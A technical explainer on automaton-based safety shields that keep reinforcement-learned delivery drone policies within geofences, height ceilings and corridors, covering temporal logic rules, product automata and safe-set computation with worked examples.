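# Automaton shields that keep learned drone policies inside geofences and airspace limits

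## What a drone shield is and what it has to enforce

A shield is a small program that checks every action a learned controller proposes before the machine carries it out, and blocks those that would lead to a breach of a written safety rule. On a drone, the controller is a policy, a program that has learned by trial and error which action to take next. The rules specify areas the drone must stay out of, heights it must stay under, and routes it must keep to. Engineers compute the shield before the flight from these rules and a model of how the drone moves. They can do this without understanding the policy, which is useful because the policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights what it will do in every situation.

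Every section uses the example of a delivery quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, flying at 10 m/s beside a no-fly zone. The customer's address is on the far side of the zone. The drone must stay below 120 m above the ground, the general limit for small drones in the European Union. Its speed is realistic for learned flight. According to *RAPTOR*, a documentation page for the open-source autopilot PX4, a learned controller tracked figures of eight at up to 12 m/s in wind of about 5 m/s.

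### How a policy learns

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, through repeated attempts at a task. At each time step the agent receives the current state, which for the delivery drone is its position and velocity, and perhaps its battery charge. The agent chooses an action, such as a new velocity. The drone then moves to a new state, partly by chance because of the wind, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The policy is the mapping from states to actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of the return, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives as R = Σ γᵗrₜ. Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. During training the agent has to explore by trying actions whose outcomes it cannot yet predict,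 usually in a simulator. In deployment the drone flies with the finished policy. Nothing in either phase forbids an action outright, although a bad action can receive a low reward.

### No-fly zones, ceilings and corridors

A no-fly zone is a volume of airspace that the drone may not enter. A ceiling is the greatest permitted height above a stated reference, which may be the ground below, the take-off point or sea level. If the delivery drone takes off from a hill and stays 110 m above its starting point, it will be 140 m above the ground when it passes over land 30 m lower than the hill, which breaks a 120 m limit measured from the ground. A corridor is a volume around a route, and the drone must stay inside it. Drone software represents such limits as geofences, which are virtual boundaries that a program checks. Keep-out fences surround forbidden areas, and keep-in fences surround permitted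 ones.

A shield has to enforce these limits in different ways. A quadrotor can stay out of a no-fly zone by braking early enough and hovering, provided the wind does not carry it in. In a narrow corridor, swerving away from one side brings the drone closer to the other.

Cameras can detect a wall but not an airspace boundary, so a shield for airspace also needs a map of the limits and a trustworthy position. The shield in *Aero-VPA* (2026) runs 100 times a second between a learned policy and the flight controller. It uses a depth image, the drone's estimate of its own motion and the next waypoint, but no map. It can avoid a tree with these inputs, but none of them contains the edge of a no-fly zone. Most flight experiments with learned policies use obstacles, so their results apply only partly to legal boundaries. An exception is *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), in which a safety filter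 stopped a quadrotor flying at more than 100 km/h before it could cross a vertical geofence.

### Why a penalty does not enforce a limit

Training a policy with a penalty for entering a no-fly zone does not keep it out if the shortcut saves more than the penalty takes away. Suppose the straight route to a customer crosses the zone and is 600 m long, while the route around it is 900 m. At 10 m/s, the flights take 60 and 90 seconds. If the delivery earns 100 points, each second subtracts 1 point and entering the zone subtracts 20, then without discounting the shortcut returns 100 − 60 − 20 = 20 points and the legal route returns 100 − 90 = 10, so a policy that has learned its task perfectly will cross the zone.

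Raising the penalty to 40 makes the detour the better choice for this customer, but crossing is again better for an address where the detour takes 50 seconds longer than the short cut. Rewards of this kind are common. In the drone example of *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025), each step reduces the reward by 0.0005 times the distance to the target plus 0.0001, so every detour lowers the total reward there too.

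A very large penalty stops deliberate crossings, but wind can still push the drone into the zone. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points, and flying close to the edge saves 5 seconds, worth 5 points, over keeping well clear. The close path has the higher expected return as long as the wind pushes the drone across in fewer than 5 flights in 1,000. If that happens in 4 flights in 1,000, the policy with the highest expected return breaks the rule once in 250 flights.

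Large penalties can also disrupt training. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, clipped the safety term of their reward at −2 per step because unbounded penalties destabilised learning. In a grid world test by Alshiekh and colleagues, an unshielded learner with large penalties never reached the top score that the shielded one reached.

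Experiments support this calculation. Alshiekh and colleagues penalised a simulated car for hitting walls, but without a shield it was still crashing at the end of training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article, describes a case closer to the delivery drone. A simulated drone carries a package across a grid of buildings, and the wind has a 5% chance of displacing it in each cell. The unshielded policy learned to take the shortest and narrowest passage, which had a relatively high risk of collision, even though collisions reduced its reward.

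Zhang and colleagues call reward shaping a "soft incentive" and add a filter that corrects the policy's commands in flight. Across 400 simulated flights through unfamiliar obstacles at 7 m/s, the filter raised the success rate from 52% to 75%. A quarter of the flights still failed, so a filter backed by a proof does not by itself make a drone reliable.

Constrained reinforcement learning is a more careful version of the penalty, in which the algorithm keeps raising the weight on breaches until their measured rate falls below a chosen tolerance. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) uses a tolerance of 0.025. With this method, designers don't have to guess the size of the penalty, but they still have to choose a tolerance, and a no-fly zone normally allows no breaches.

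### From traffic lights to learned policies

Shields come from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) addresses circuits too complex to verify as a whole. Its example is a traffic-light controller where a highway meets a farm road. However complicated the controller's program is, some rules must always hold: the two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other.

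A table of forbidden outputs is enough to enforce the first two rules. The rule about changing over depends on what the lights showed a moment earlier, so the shield needs memory. Bloem and colleagues use an automaton for this, a finite set of states with labelled transitions between them, in which one state marks that a rule has been broken. The shield corrects the controller's output only when necessary, and then as little as possible. It also makes certification easier, because an inspector can examine the shield, or the procedure that generated it, instead of the controller.

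Alshiekh and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning in a 2017 preprint, published as a conference paper in 2018. That same year, Nathan Fulton and André Platzer published a related method, developed independently, that relies on a theorem prover. Above all, a shield for a learning system must act early enough. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. Braking at the edge is useless, so the shield has to step in while the car can still stop. The same applies to a drone flying at 10 m/s. Its shield must therefore keep it within the safe set, which is all the states from which it can obey every rule forever, whatever the modelled wind does. Designers compute this set before take-off by solving a kind of game against the wind.

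### Before the policy or after it

The shield can go before or after the policy. For example, the delivery drone might be able to fly north, south, east or west or hover, with a no-fly zone just to its east. A shield placed before the policy sends it a list of allowed actions without "east", and the policy picks from that list. A shield placed after the policy checks the action the policy has picked. It passes "north" through unchanged but replaces "east" with another action, such as "hover".

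A shield placed before the policy gives it a list of safe actions, and the policy chooses among them using what it has learned about the task. The policy must be able to accept such a list. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that several standard learning algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, have versions that can. A shield placed after the policy works with any finished policy, even one from a supplier who reveals nothing about it. If the policy ranks its preferred actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. This kind of shield has to stay on in deployment, because training does not guarantee that the policy has stopped choosing unsafe actions.

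Many drone policies output numbers, such as a speed in each direction, with too many possible values to list. A program that runs after the policy can look for the allowed command nearest to the proposed one. The filter of Zhang and colleagues does this with accelerations. It takes about 0.09 milliseconds per correction on average, and in their harder simulated tests it changed the command at 13% of control steps. It uses a control barrier function, a formula whose value is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety, and the filter limits how fast that value may fall. Such filters are closely related to automaton shields, and much of the flight evidence comes from them, but they have no automaton to keep track of earlier events.

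### Where in the drone's software the shield sits

A drone's software has several layers. At the top, a mission planner chooses which address to serve and which waypoints to follow, and the autopilot turns those waypoints into motor commands. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* shows the steps for multirotor drones. A position controller turns the distance to the next target point into a velocity, and a velocity controller turns that into an acceleration. The autopilot converts the acceleration into a total thrust and an attitude (the drone's tilt and heading), since a quadrotor moves sideways by tilting. Further controllers turn the attitude into rotation rates and those rates into motor commands. An outside program can send commands at seven of these levels, from positions down to single motors, as PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)* explains, and the autopilot disables the controllers that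 those commands bypass.

Learned policies operate at almost every level. Navigation policies mostly output waypoints or velocities, according to the survey in *Physics-Aware End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control with Actuator Dynamics* (2026). In *Reinforcement Learning for Delivery Drone-Based Participatory Sensing in Dynamic Environments* (2026), one policy assigns tasks to delivery drones and a lower-level one commands their velocity. Zhang and colleagues' policy outputs thrust and attitude 100 times a second. The reason for working at a lower level, according to *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (2022), is that policies that command thrust and rotation rates can fly much more aggressive manoeuvres than those that command velocities. RAPTOR, the controller from the PX4 documentation, drives the motors directly with a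 network of only 2,084 parameters. In *VLN on the Fly* (2026), RAPTOR takes its target positions from a separate planner.

The layer determines what a shield can prevent and what it has to take on trust.

| The policy outputs | A shield there can block | It has to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | A waypoint inside the zone, or a leg that crosses it | The autopilot holding the line between waypoints, also in wind |
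| Velocities | A velocity from which the drone could no longer stop in time | The autopilot reaching the commanded velocity promptly |
| Thrust and attitude | A tilt that builds up too much speed towards the boundary | The autopilot reaching the commanded tilt, and a model that includes tilting |
| Motor commands | In principle, any motion that leads to a breach | A detailed model of rotors and airframe |

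The shield in the last row is hard to compute, although that row looks the most attractive. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* models a quadrotor with 13 state variables. Dividing each into just ten intervals gives 10¹³ combinations, but current shielding methods cope with billions of states, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Position and velocity in a horizontal plane need only four variables, or 10,000 combinations at the same resolution, which is a strong argument for shielding at the velocity layer. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) uses this layer. Because PX4 follows velocity commands well, the filter can treat the whole autopilot as a simple delay with a single time constant.

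That simplification holds only while the lower layers keep up. Rabiei and colleagues trained a policy on a simplified quadrotor that takes on any commanded pitch angle at once, then moved it to a fuller simulation in which a separate controller had to produce the angle. The drone had to reach a target lying exactly on a line it was not allowed to cross. With a slow and poorly damped controller it sometimes crossed. With faster or better damped settings it never did, in 100 trials for each setting. They also prove a lower bound on the probability that the drone stays safe for the whole flight:

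1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD) / (1 − α)

The first loss, δ, is the tolerance from training. The rest comes from imperfect tracking. Here e₀ is the error at the start, D is the total change in the policy's commands during the flight, β is the share of each change that turns into new error, α (between 0 and 1) is the fraction of an error that remains after each step, and L is the effect of errors on the drone's path. A policy that keeps changing the commanded pitch angle weakens the guarantee even if every command is sound.

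Their policy had no shield, but a shield that checks commands instead of actual motion has the same problem. Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter (2026) prove this in *FastBridge* for barrier-function filters that command accelerations. A real quadrotor first has to tilt, so its acceleration differs from the commanded one. If the difference is large enough in the wrong direction, the guarantee fails even though every command passed the check.

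In the running example, the policy outputs velocities, and the shield sits between the policy and the autopilot, PX4. The policy and the shield both run on a small companion computer aboard the drone. If that computer freezes, the commands stop. PX4 requires a signal at least twice a second, and after a timeout it lands the drone or carries out another preset action, bypassing the shield.

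## Writing airspace limits as an automaton

Before engineers can compute a shield, they have to translate each airspace limit from ordinary language into a rule that a program can check at every time step. "Stay out of the zone" doesn't specify how often the program checks, or whether clipping a corner between two checks counts as a breach. They usually write each rule as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Standard software then converts the formula into an automaton.

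### From a sentence to a formula

A formula is built from propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each time step. For the delivery drone, *zone* is true when the drone is inside the no-fly zone, *high* when it is above its ceiling, and *corridor* when it is inside its corridor. The symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". Linear temporal logic, the notation that Alshiekh and colleagues use, adds operators for time. The formula G p ("always p") requires p to hold at every step from now on, and X p ("next p") requires p to hold at the following step. The formula p U q ("p until q") requires q to become true at some point and p to hold at every step before that.

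The three basic limits need only "always":

- G ¬zone: the drone is never in the no-fly zone.
- G ¬high: the drone is never above the ceiling.
- G corridor: the drone is never outside the corridor.

Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu's *Formal Specification and Synthesis of Mission Plans for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* uses the same pattern for a map with several restricted zones, joining the zones with "or" in one formula, G ¬(roz₁ ∨ … ∨ roz₄).

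The "until" operator, U, is useful for permissions. The formula ¬zone U permit means that the drone must stay out of the zone until an authority lets it in. It also requires that permission eventually arrives, which no shield can bring about. The weaker version, W, drops that requirement, so the drone stays out forever if permission never comes.

Shields normally enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every breach shows up within a finite stretch of flight and nothing that happens later can repair it. "The drone eventually delivers the parcel" is not a safety property, since an undelivered parcel might still arrive. Bloem and colleagues explain in a 2017 article that a shield would never enforce such a rule, because it interferes only when it must and there is always more time to comply. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement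 Learning* gives the example "Reach the target within 30 minutes."

The truth of a proposition depends on measurements, and a related notation, signal temporal logic, includes those measurements in the formula. *Online Monitoring and Risk Assessment of Non-Cooperative UAVs* (2026) describes each region by a condition θ(x) ≥ 0, where x is the aircraft's state and θ is a smooth function that equals zero on the boundary. For a 120 m ceiling, θ could be 120 − h, where h is the height. A drone at 112 m then keeps the rule with 8 m to spare. This margin, called the robustness, shrinks as the drone approaches a breach. An automaton receives only a yes or a no, so an automaton shield needs a model of the drone's motion to determine how close a breach is.

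The proposition also has to cover the time between checks. At 10 m/s and one check per second, the drone travels 10 m between checks and can pass up to 5 m inside a right-angled corner of the zone without being inside at either check. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a geofence specification for Volocopter aircraft that deals with this. It tests whether the line of flight crosses the fence polygon, computes the distance to each side, and estimates the time left before a breach. The monitor warns the remote pilot but does not block anything.

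### When a rule needs memory

A safety automaton reads the propositions at each step and updates its state. The flight obeys the rule as long as the automaton never enters its breach state. For G ¬zone, the automaton has only two states, "no breach so far" and "breach". A program could check the same rule by testing one bit at each step, so a plain fence doesn't need an automaton.

A complicated rule may still need no memory. Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.51 Operating limitations for small unmanned aircraft* gives the American height limit as 400 feet above ground level, but a drone within 400 feet of a structure may fly up to 400 feet above the structure's top. The formula is long, but it depends only on the present moment, so the answer is still one bit.

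Memory becomes necessary when the same position is allowed at one time and forbidden at another because of what happened before. An example is "leave the restricted zone within two steps". As a formula, with *zone* now standing for the restricted zone, it is

G (zone → (X ¬zone ∨ XX ¬zone)).

Whenever the drone is in the zone, it must be outside at one of the next two checks. The automaton has four states:

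| State | Meaning | If the next check finds the drone outside | If the next check finds it inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Outside the zone | Stay in A | Go to B |
| B | Inside for one check | Go to A | Go to C |
| C | Inside for two checks in a row | Go to A | Go to Breach |
| Breach | Rule broken | Stay in Breach | Stay in Breach |

Suppose the drone is outside, inside, inside, outside, inside, inside and inside at seven consecutive checks. Starting from A, the automaton moves through A, B, C, A, B, C and Breach. A map of forbidden positions cannot express this rule, because the drone may have hovered on one spot for the last three checks, and only the last of them breaks the rule.

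The table also lets a drone get a fresh allowance by leaving the zone for a single check, because the automaton then goes back to A. If the authority wants to limit total time in the zone, engineers need a different automaton that counts visits over a longer period.

Height rules can also need memory. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) uses a simplified model of an F-16 fighter jet that must always stay between 300 m and 13,000 m. Checking this rule takes one bit of memory. Under another rule, whenever the jet drops below 500 m, it must climb to at least 700 m within a set time and stay there for a set time. To check this, a program has to time both the climb and the stay.

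Expiring permissions are the clearest example of what an automaton adds. Suppose the delivery drone has permission to cross the no-fly zone for 60 seconds. With an automaton that counts down the 60 seconds, the shield can admit the drone and turn it back while there is still time to leave. A shield without memory could instead check a bit, sent by the traffic service, that is true while the permission lasts, but it would have to allow for the bit turning false at any step. Since the drone cannot leave the zone instantly, that shield would never let it in.

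Time limits make the automaton larger. In tests by Bloem and colleagues, a rule that something must happen within 256 steps needed 259 states. A 60-second permission therefore needs about 60 states if the shield takes one step per second, and about 6,000 if it takes 100. A separate countdown that ticks once a second keeps the number of states small, but is accurate only to the second.

### Combining several rules

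A drone has to obey all its rules at once, so engineers combine the automata into a product that runs them in parallel. Each product state lists one state from each automaton, and all the automata update together at each check. For two automata with transition functions δ₁ and δ₂, the product moves from (q₁, q₂) to (δ₁(q₁, σ), δ₂(q₂, σ)), where σ stands for the current values of all propositions. The product is in breach as soon as any of the automata is.

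Combining rules multiplies their numbers of non-breach states. A plain fence has one such state, the two-step rule has three, and a 60-second permission has 61 (one for "no permission" and one for each second left). Together they have up to 1 × 3 × 61 = 183 states, plus one for a breach.

Engineers then combine this product with a second automaton that models how the drone and the wind can behave. Limits can emerge from the combination that nobody wrote down. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Water can flow in at up to 2 litres a second, and after the valve opens it must stay open for at least three seconds:

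G ((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)).

Their shield keeps the valve closed when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could fill the tank before the shield is allowed to close the valve again. The 93-litre limit comes from solving a game on the 602-state combined automaton and does not appear in any of the rules. Similarly, a drone that must hold each new heading for three seconds has to turn away from a boundary earlier than one that can turn at any time.

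The construction also limits the guarantee to behaviour that the model allows. If the tank or the drone does anything else, Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won from then on. A gust stronger than the modelled wind can therefore push the drone into the zone without counting as a shield failure under this definition.

### Height above what?

The formula G ¬high is the same for every ceiling, but the program that sets *high* needs a reference for height. The European rule, *UAS.OPEN.010 General provisions* from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), requires a drone flying over natural slopes to stay within 120 m of the closest point of the earth's surface. The British aviation regulator's guidance, *GM1 UAS.OPEN.010 General Provisions*, explains that this is a geometric distance, not a vertical height. The American limit refers to height above ground level, which pilots normally measure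 straight down.

On a slope, these references give different answers. Suppose the delivery drone takes off from a 30-degree hillside, at a point 500 m above sea level, and the airspace above 580 m is closed to drones. The drone climbs 100 m and then flies level for 52 m in the downhill direction, which takes about five seconds. The ground below it is now 30 m lower than the take-off point.

| Height measured from | Drone's height | Limit | Result |
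|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off point | 100 m | 120 m | Legal |
| Nearest ground | 113 m | 120 m | Legal |
| Ground directly below | 130 m | 120 m | Breach |
| Sea level | 600 m | 580 m | Breach |

The distance to the nearest ground is 130 × cos 30°, or about 113 m. After another 15 m downhill, this distance exceeds 120 m and the flight breaks the European rule as well, although the drone is still 100 m above its take-off point.

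Steeper ground increases the difference between a drone's height above the ground directly below it and its distance from the nearest ground. EASA confirms that a drone within 120 m of a hillside is legal even if it is more than 120 m above the valley floor. A drone hovering level with the top of a 300 m vertical cliff would be 300 m above the valley floor but could be only 50 m from the cliff face.

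Height above the take-off point is the easiest for a shield to compute because it needs no map. Height above the ground directly below and distance to the nearest ground both need a terrain map, and finding the nearest ground also means searching that map in every direction. A shield can avoid this search by keeping the drone less than 120 m above the ground directly below. The nearest ground is never farther away than the ground directly below, so the drone always satisfies the European distance limit. However, this stricter rule blocks some legal flights, including the one in the table. The margin should cover errors in the measured height.

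### Six rules for one drone mission

Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, built automata for a complete drone mission, in work they first presented in 2016. They shielded a human operator and an automatic planner, not a learned policy. At each step, the operator and planner send the drone's next waypoint to the autopilot, and the shield can replace it. An overworked operator might forget a rule, for instance, or faulty software might garble a waypoint. The map has 15 waypoints, and the drone must keep six rules:

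1. It may fly only to directly connected waypoints.
2. It may not stay at a waypoint with poor communication.
3. It must leave the restricted operating zone within 2 steps.
4. It may not visit the locations on an adversary's path more than once in any 3 steps.
5. If a sensor on the ground reports a target, it must visit a waypoint assigned to that sensor within 7 steps.
6. Once its battery is low, it must return to the landing site within 10 steps.

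There are two ground sensors, so rule 5 has two versions. The table shows some of the results, which were computed on a laptop. The recovery column is explained below.

| Rules combined | States in the product | Fewest steps to recover, with the operator's help | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 5 | 12 s |
| 1 and 2 | 16 | 5 | 14 s |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 19 | 5 | 19 s |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 23 | 5 | 28 s |
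| 1 and 5 (first sensor) | 84 | 6 | 173 s |
| 1, 2, 3 and 5 (first sensor) | 100 | 6 | 307 s |
| 1 and 6 | 115 | 7 | 690 s |

The automaton for rule 1 has a state for each waypoint and one for a breach. Rule 2 adds no states, because the automaton already records where the drone is, and a ban on staying there only removes transitions. The limit on time in the restricted zone adds only three states, because time has to be counted only at the few waypoints inside the zone. Deadlines that can start anywhere on the map require many more states and much more computing time. The low-battery rule multiplies the states by seven and the computing time by almost 60. Humphrey and colleagues do not report a computing time for all six rules together.

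The computation also takes longer on larger maps. With rule 1 alone, it took half a second for 8 waypoints and 122 seconds for 31. A waypoint map is also very coarse compared with the positions and velocities that a shield for the delivery drone has to cover.

#### Why recovery could not be guaranteed

After correcting a waypoint, a shield should quickly return control to the operator. Bloem and colleagues had earlier developed k-stabilizing shields, which deviate from the operator's commands for at most k steps after each wrong command. For the drone mission, no such shield exists for any k.

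Humphrey and colleagues explain this with an example. The operator orders the drone to watch waypoint 12, inside the restricted zone. The planner sends it to waypoint 11, then to 12, and then tells it to stay. That would be a third step in the zone, so the shield sends the drone to waypoint 15 instead. The planner continues as if the drone were at 12. When the operator next asks for waypoint 13, the planner orders a direct flight there, but 15 and 13 are not connected, so the shield has to route the drone through 14. If the operator then asks for 12 again, the shield has to send the drone back to 15. With unlucky orders, the drone never catches up with the position the planner assumes, even after only one mistake.

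Their alternative, the admissible shield, recovers in the fewest steps possible wherever it can guarantee recovery within some number of steps. Elsewhere it chooses the correction that allows the fastest recovery if the operator's next commands happen to help. For example, if the drone is at waypoint 14 but the planner has it at 13, and the operator orders it to wait at 13, the shield can fly it there so that the two positions match again. The recovery column in the table gives the fewest steps such a recovery can take. In both cases, the shield enforces the safety rules at every step and can handle new mistakes during a recovery.

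Much of the computing time goes to planning for recovery. After a wrong command, the shield must consider every legal command the operator might have meant and track all the resulting states in parallel. In the worst case, the work doubles with each additional state in the product. But the number of states alone doesn't predict the actual time well. In the 2017 tests by Bloem and colleagues, the 259-state deadline rule took 39 seconds, while another rule with only 14 states took 168 seconds because a mistake under that rule left many more possibilities to track.

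The same article describes a shield placed before the operator, who chooses from a list of safe waypoints. Nobody has to infer what the operator meant, and the time for rules 1 and 6 falls from 690 seconds to 1.6. The computer was faster, but not by nearly enough to explain the drop. A learned policy that reads the drone's true position at every step is in a similar situation, even with the shield after it, because its next choice starts from that position. Endless deviation is a greater danger one layer up, where a mission planner may keep working from an outdated plan.

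*Vulnerabilities Analysis and Secure Controlling for Unmanned Aerial System* (2024) comes closer to a real autopilot, again without a learned policy. It describes an automaton generated from a no-fly-zone rule and tested with the ArduPilot autopilot in simulation. When a simulated attack deleted the drone's waypoints and led it towards the zone, the automaton detected the attack and sent the drone back to its launch point. This single scenario shows that the method can run alongside an autopilot, but it is little evidence of how reliable the method is.

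### Errors in the specification

A shield is proven safe only with respect to its formula and model, and either can be wrong. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that a shield gives no protection against states that the model wrongly marks as harmless. If the map places the western edge of a no-fly zone 30 m too far east, the delivery drone can fly 30 m into the real zone while the automaton stays in its "no breach" state. Official zone data reduces this risk, but the shield cannot detect such an error.

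A wrong height reference is just as hard to notice. A shield that measures height from the take-off point would let the hillside flight described above continue beyond the European legal limit of 120 m from the nearest ground. Tests on a flat field would not reveal the mistake, because the take-off point and the ground are at the same height there.

Engineers can also leave a rule out. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) discusses an attempt to verify a drone's control system against Britain's Rules of the Air. Formalising all of the Rules' some 15,000 words was not practical, so the researchers selected the important rules. One requires aircraft near an aerodrome to make all turns to the left unless told otherwise. A shield built without this rule would let the drone turn right there, even though the shield's proof would still be correct.

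Recorded flights help find such errors. Baumeister and colleagues ran their monitors on logs of flights that followed or broke the rules, and refined the requirements before connecting the monitors to any aircraft. This can catch a wrong height reference if the logs include hilly ground and someone has independently marked which flights were legal, but it cannot reveal a missing rule that nobody thought of.

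Finally, two rules may conflict. If one requires an altitude of at least 130 m over a town and another at most 120 m, every flight over the town breaks one of them. If the drone has to start there, no shield exists, and the computation reports this. Other conflicts are easier to miss. Suppose one rule requires the drone to leave a restricted zone within two steps, and another requires it to hold its position for three steps after entering. The computation succeeds, but the shield never lets the drone enter the zone, because entering would lead to a breach. The operator sees only that the drone does not follow a route through the zone.

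Software from Bloem and colleagues can trace this by finding, for each blocked action, a smallest set of rules that is enough to forbid it. In the example, it would name only the two conflicting rules. Someone then has to decide which rule to relax. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation* (2026) describes a system that turns spoken or written instructions into temporal logic and repairs them when the planner finds no solution. It may relax task goals, but it should not relax an airspace limit, since neither the operator nor the software has the authority to do so.

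## Working out which actions to block

Once engineers have combined the rules and the drone's possible motions in one automaton, software can work out which actions the shield must block in each state. A state includes the drone's position and speed, plus anything else the automaton has to track to apply the rules, such as the seconds left on a permission. Some actions lead straight to a breach, and these are easy to find. Others take the drone to a dangerous state, where no rule is broken yet but a breach can no longer be ruled out. For example, a drone is in a dangerous state if its permission to be in a zone expires in five seconds but it needs eight seconds to reach the edge.

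### A game against the surroundings

Engineers treat the flight as a game between the drone and its surroundings. In each round the drone picks an action, and the surroundings then determine which of the outcomes allowed by the model occurs. The drone loses if it ever reaches a forbidden state. In the grid example of *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone flying north from cell 3A either arrives in 3B or is pushed north-east into 4B by the wind. Treating the wind as an opponent means that the result holds for every sequence of gusts in the model, regardless of how likely each gust is.

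A state is dangerous if the surroundings can force a breach from it whatever the drone does. In the same grid, cell 4A is dangerous because the wind can carry the drone into the building in 5B whether the drone flies north or east. The remaining states form the safe set. From each of them, the drone has at least one action whose outcomes all lie in the safe set, so it can keep choosing such actions forever.

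The algorithm starts from the forbidden states and works backwards:

1. Mark every state in which a rule is broken.
2. Go through the unmarked states. If every action available in a state has at least one marked outcome, mark that state too.
3. Repeat step 2 until a complete pass marks nothing new.
4. In each unmarked state, allow the actions that have no marked outcome and block the others.

The first pass finds the states from which the surroundings can force a breach in one step, the second pass adds those that are two steps away, and so on. The procedure has to end, because the number of states is finite and a marked state never loses its mark. In symbols, S₀ contains all states in which no rule is broken, and each pass computes

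Sₖ₊₁ = {s in Sₖ : some action in s has all its outcomes in Sₖ}.

When Sₖ₊₁ equals Sₖ, that set is the safe set.

Rechecking every state in every pass wastes time. A faster program keeps a count, for each state, of the actions that have no marked outcome. Whenever it marks a state, it follows the transitions into that state backwards and lowers the affected counts. It also marks any state whose count falls to zero. The program handles each transition only once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. If the delivery drone's position and velocity take up 10,000 cells and its rules have 183 states, as in the earlier examples, the graph has 1.83 million states. With nine actions per state and five possible outcomes per action, it has about 82 million transitions, which is manageable on a laptop. In flight, the shield only has to look up the current state in the finished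 table.

The shield in step 4 also interferes as little as it can without losing its guarantee. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) shows that it overrides an action only if some disturbance in the model could otherwise take the system out of the safe set. When the shield blocks an action, several allowed ones may be available, and choosing among them is a separate problem.

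### A worked example in still air

Suppose the delivery drone is flying straight towards the edge of the no-fly zone. Its distance n is measured in cells, and n = 1 is the last legal cell. Its speed v is 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. In each step the drone first changes its speed by at most 1, and then n falls by the new speed. If a cell is 5 m long and a step lasts one second, speed 2 is the drone's usual 10 m/s. In still air every action has exactly one outcome. Wind would add outcomes and increase the safe distances.

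The algorithm first marks every state with n below 1. Its first pass then marks one more state, n = 1 with v = 2. There the drone can brake only to speed 1, which takes it to n = 0, and keeping its speed would take it even lower. At n = 1 with v = 1, the drone can brake to 0 and stay where it is. At n = 2 with v = 2, braking takes it to n = 1 with v = 1, which is safe.

In the second pass, the algorithm looks for states in which every action leads to a marked state. There are none, so it stops. Speeds 0 and 1 are safe from n = 1, and speed 2 is safe only from n = 2. The shield follows from this:

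| Distance n | New speeds allowed at v = 0 | New speeds allowed at v = 1 | New speeds allowed at v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | None (dangerous state) |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 4 or more | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |

In the n = 3 row, a drone at speed 1 could accelerate to speed 2 and arrive at n = 1, which is still a legal cell. But at that speed, even braking would then take it across the boundary, so the shield blocks the acceleration two cells before the last legal cell. The drone may still fly on to n = 1 at speed 1 and stop there.

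### Looking further than the next position

A simpler program could predict the drone's next position and block the action only if that position is forbidden. In the example, this check blocks the same actions as the shield in every safe state except two. In both, the drone is at n = 3, with a present speed of 1 or 2, and the check lets it choose speed 2 because n = 1 is legal. One step later, the check rejects every available action because a breach is unavoidable.

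Looking two steps ahead would be enough here, but faster drones need a longer look-ahead. Suppose the drone can reach speed 5 and still changes its speed by only 1 per step. If it arrives at n = 10 with speed 5 and brakes as hard as it can, it passes through n = 6, 3 and 1 and reaches 0 on the fourth step. A program has to look five steps ahead to reject the action that brought the drone to n = 10 at that speed.

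Some shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes an online method that judges actions over a limited number of future steps, which avoids computing the shield for all states in advance. However, Corsi and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers only those steps. The drone may be within its limits at the last step and still be heading for a breach.

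A program can avoid this problem by requiring the look-ahead to end somewhere the drone is known to be safe. Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, flying a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.1, through a narrowing canyon in their laboratory. During the flight, their program computes two sets of states for each proposed action. The forward set contains every state the drone could reach over the next few steps if it kept applying that action, under any disturbance in the model. The backward set contains every state from which the drone could return to its present state, whichever of those disturbances occurred. The program accepts the action if the forward set touches no obstacle and lies completely inside the backward set. A drone that takes off in a safe state can therefore always return to one.

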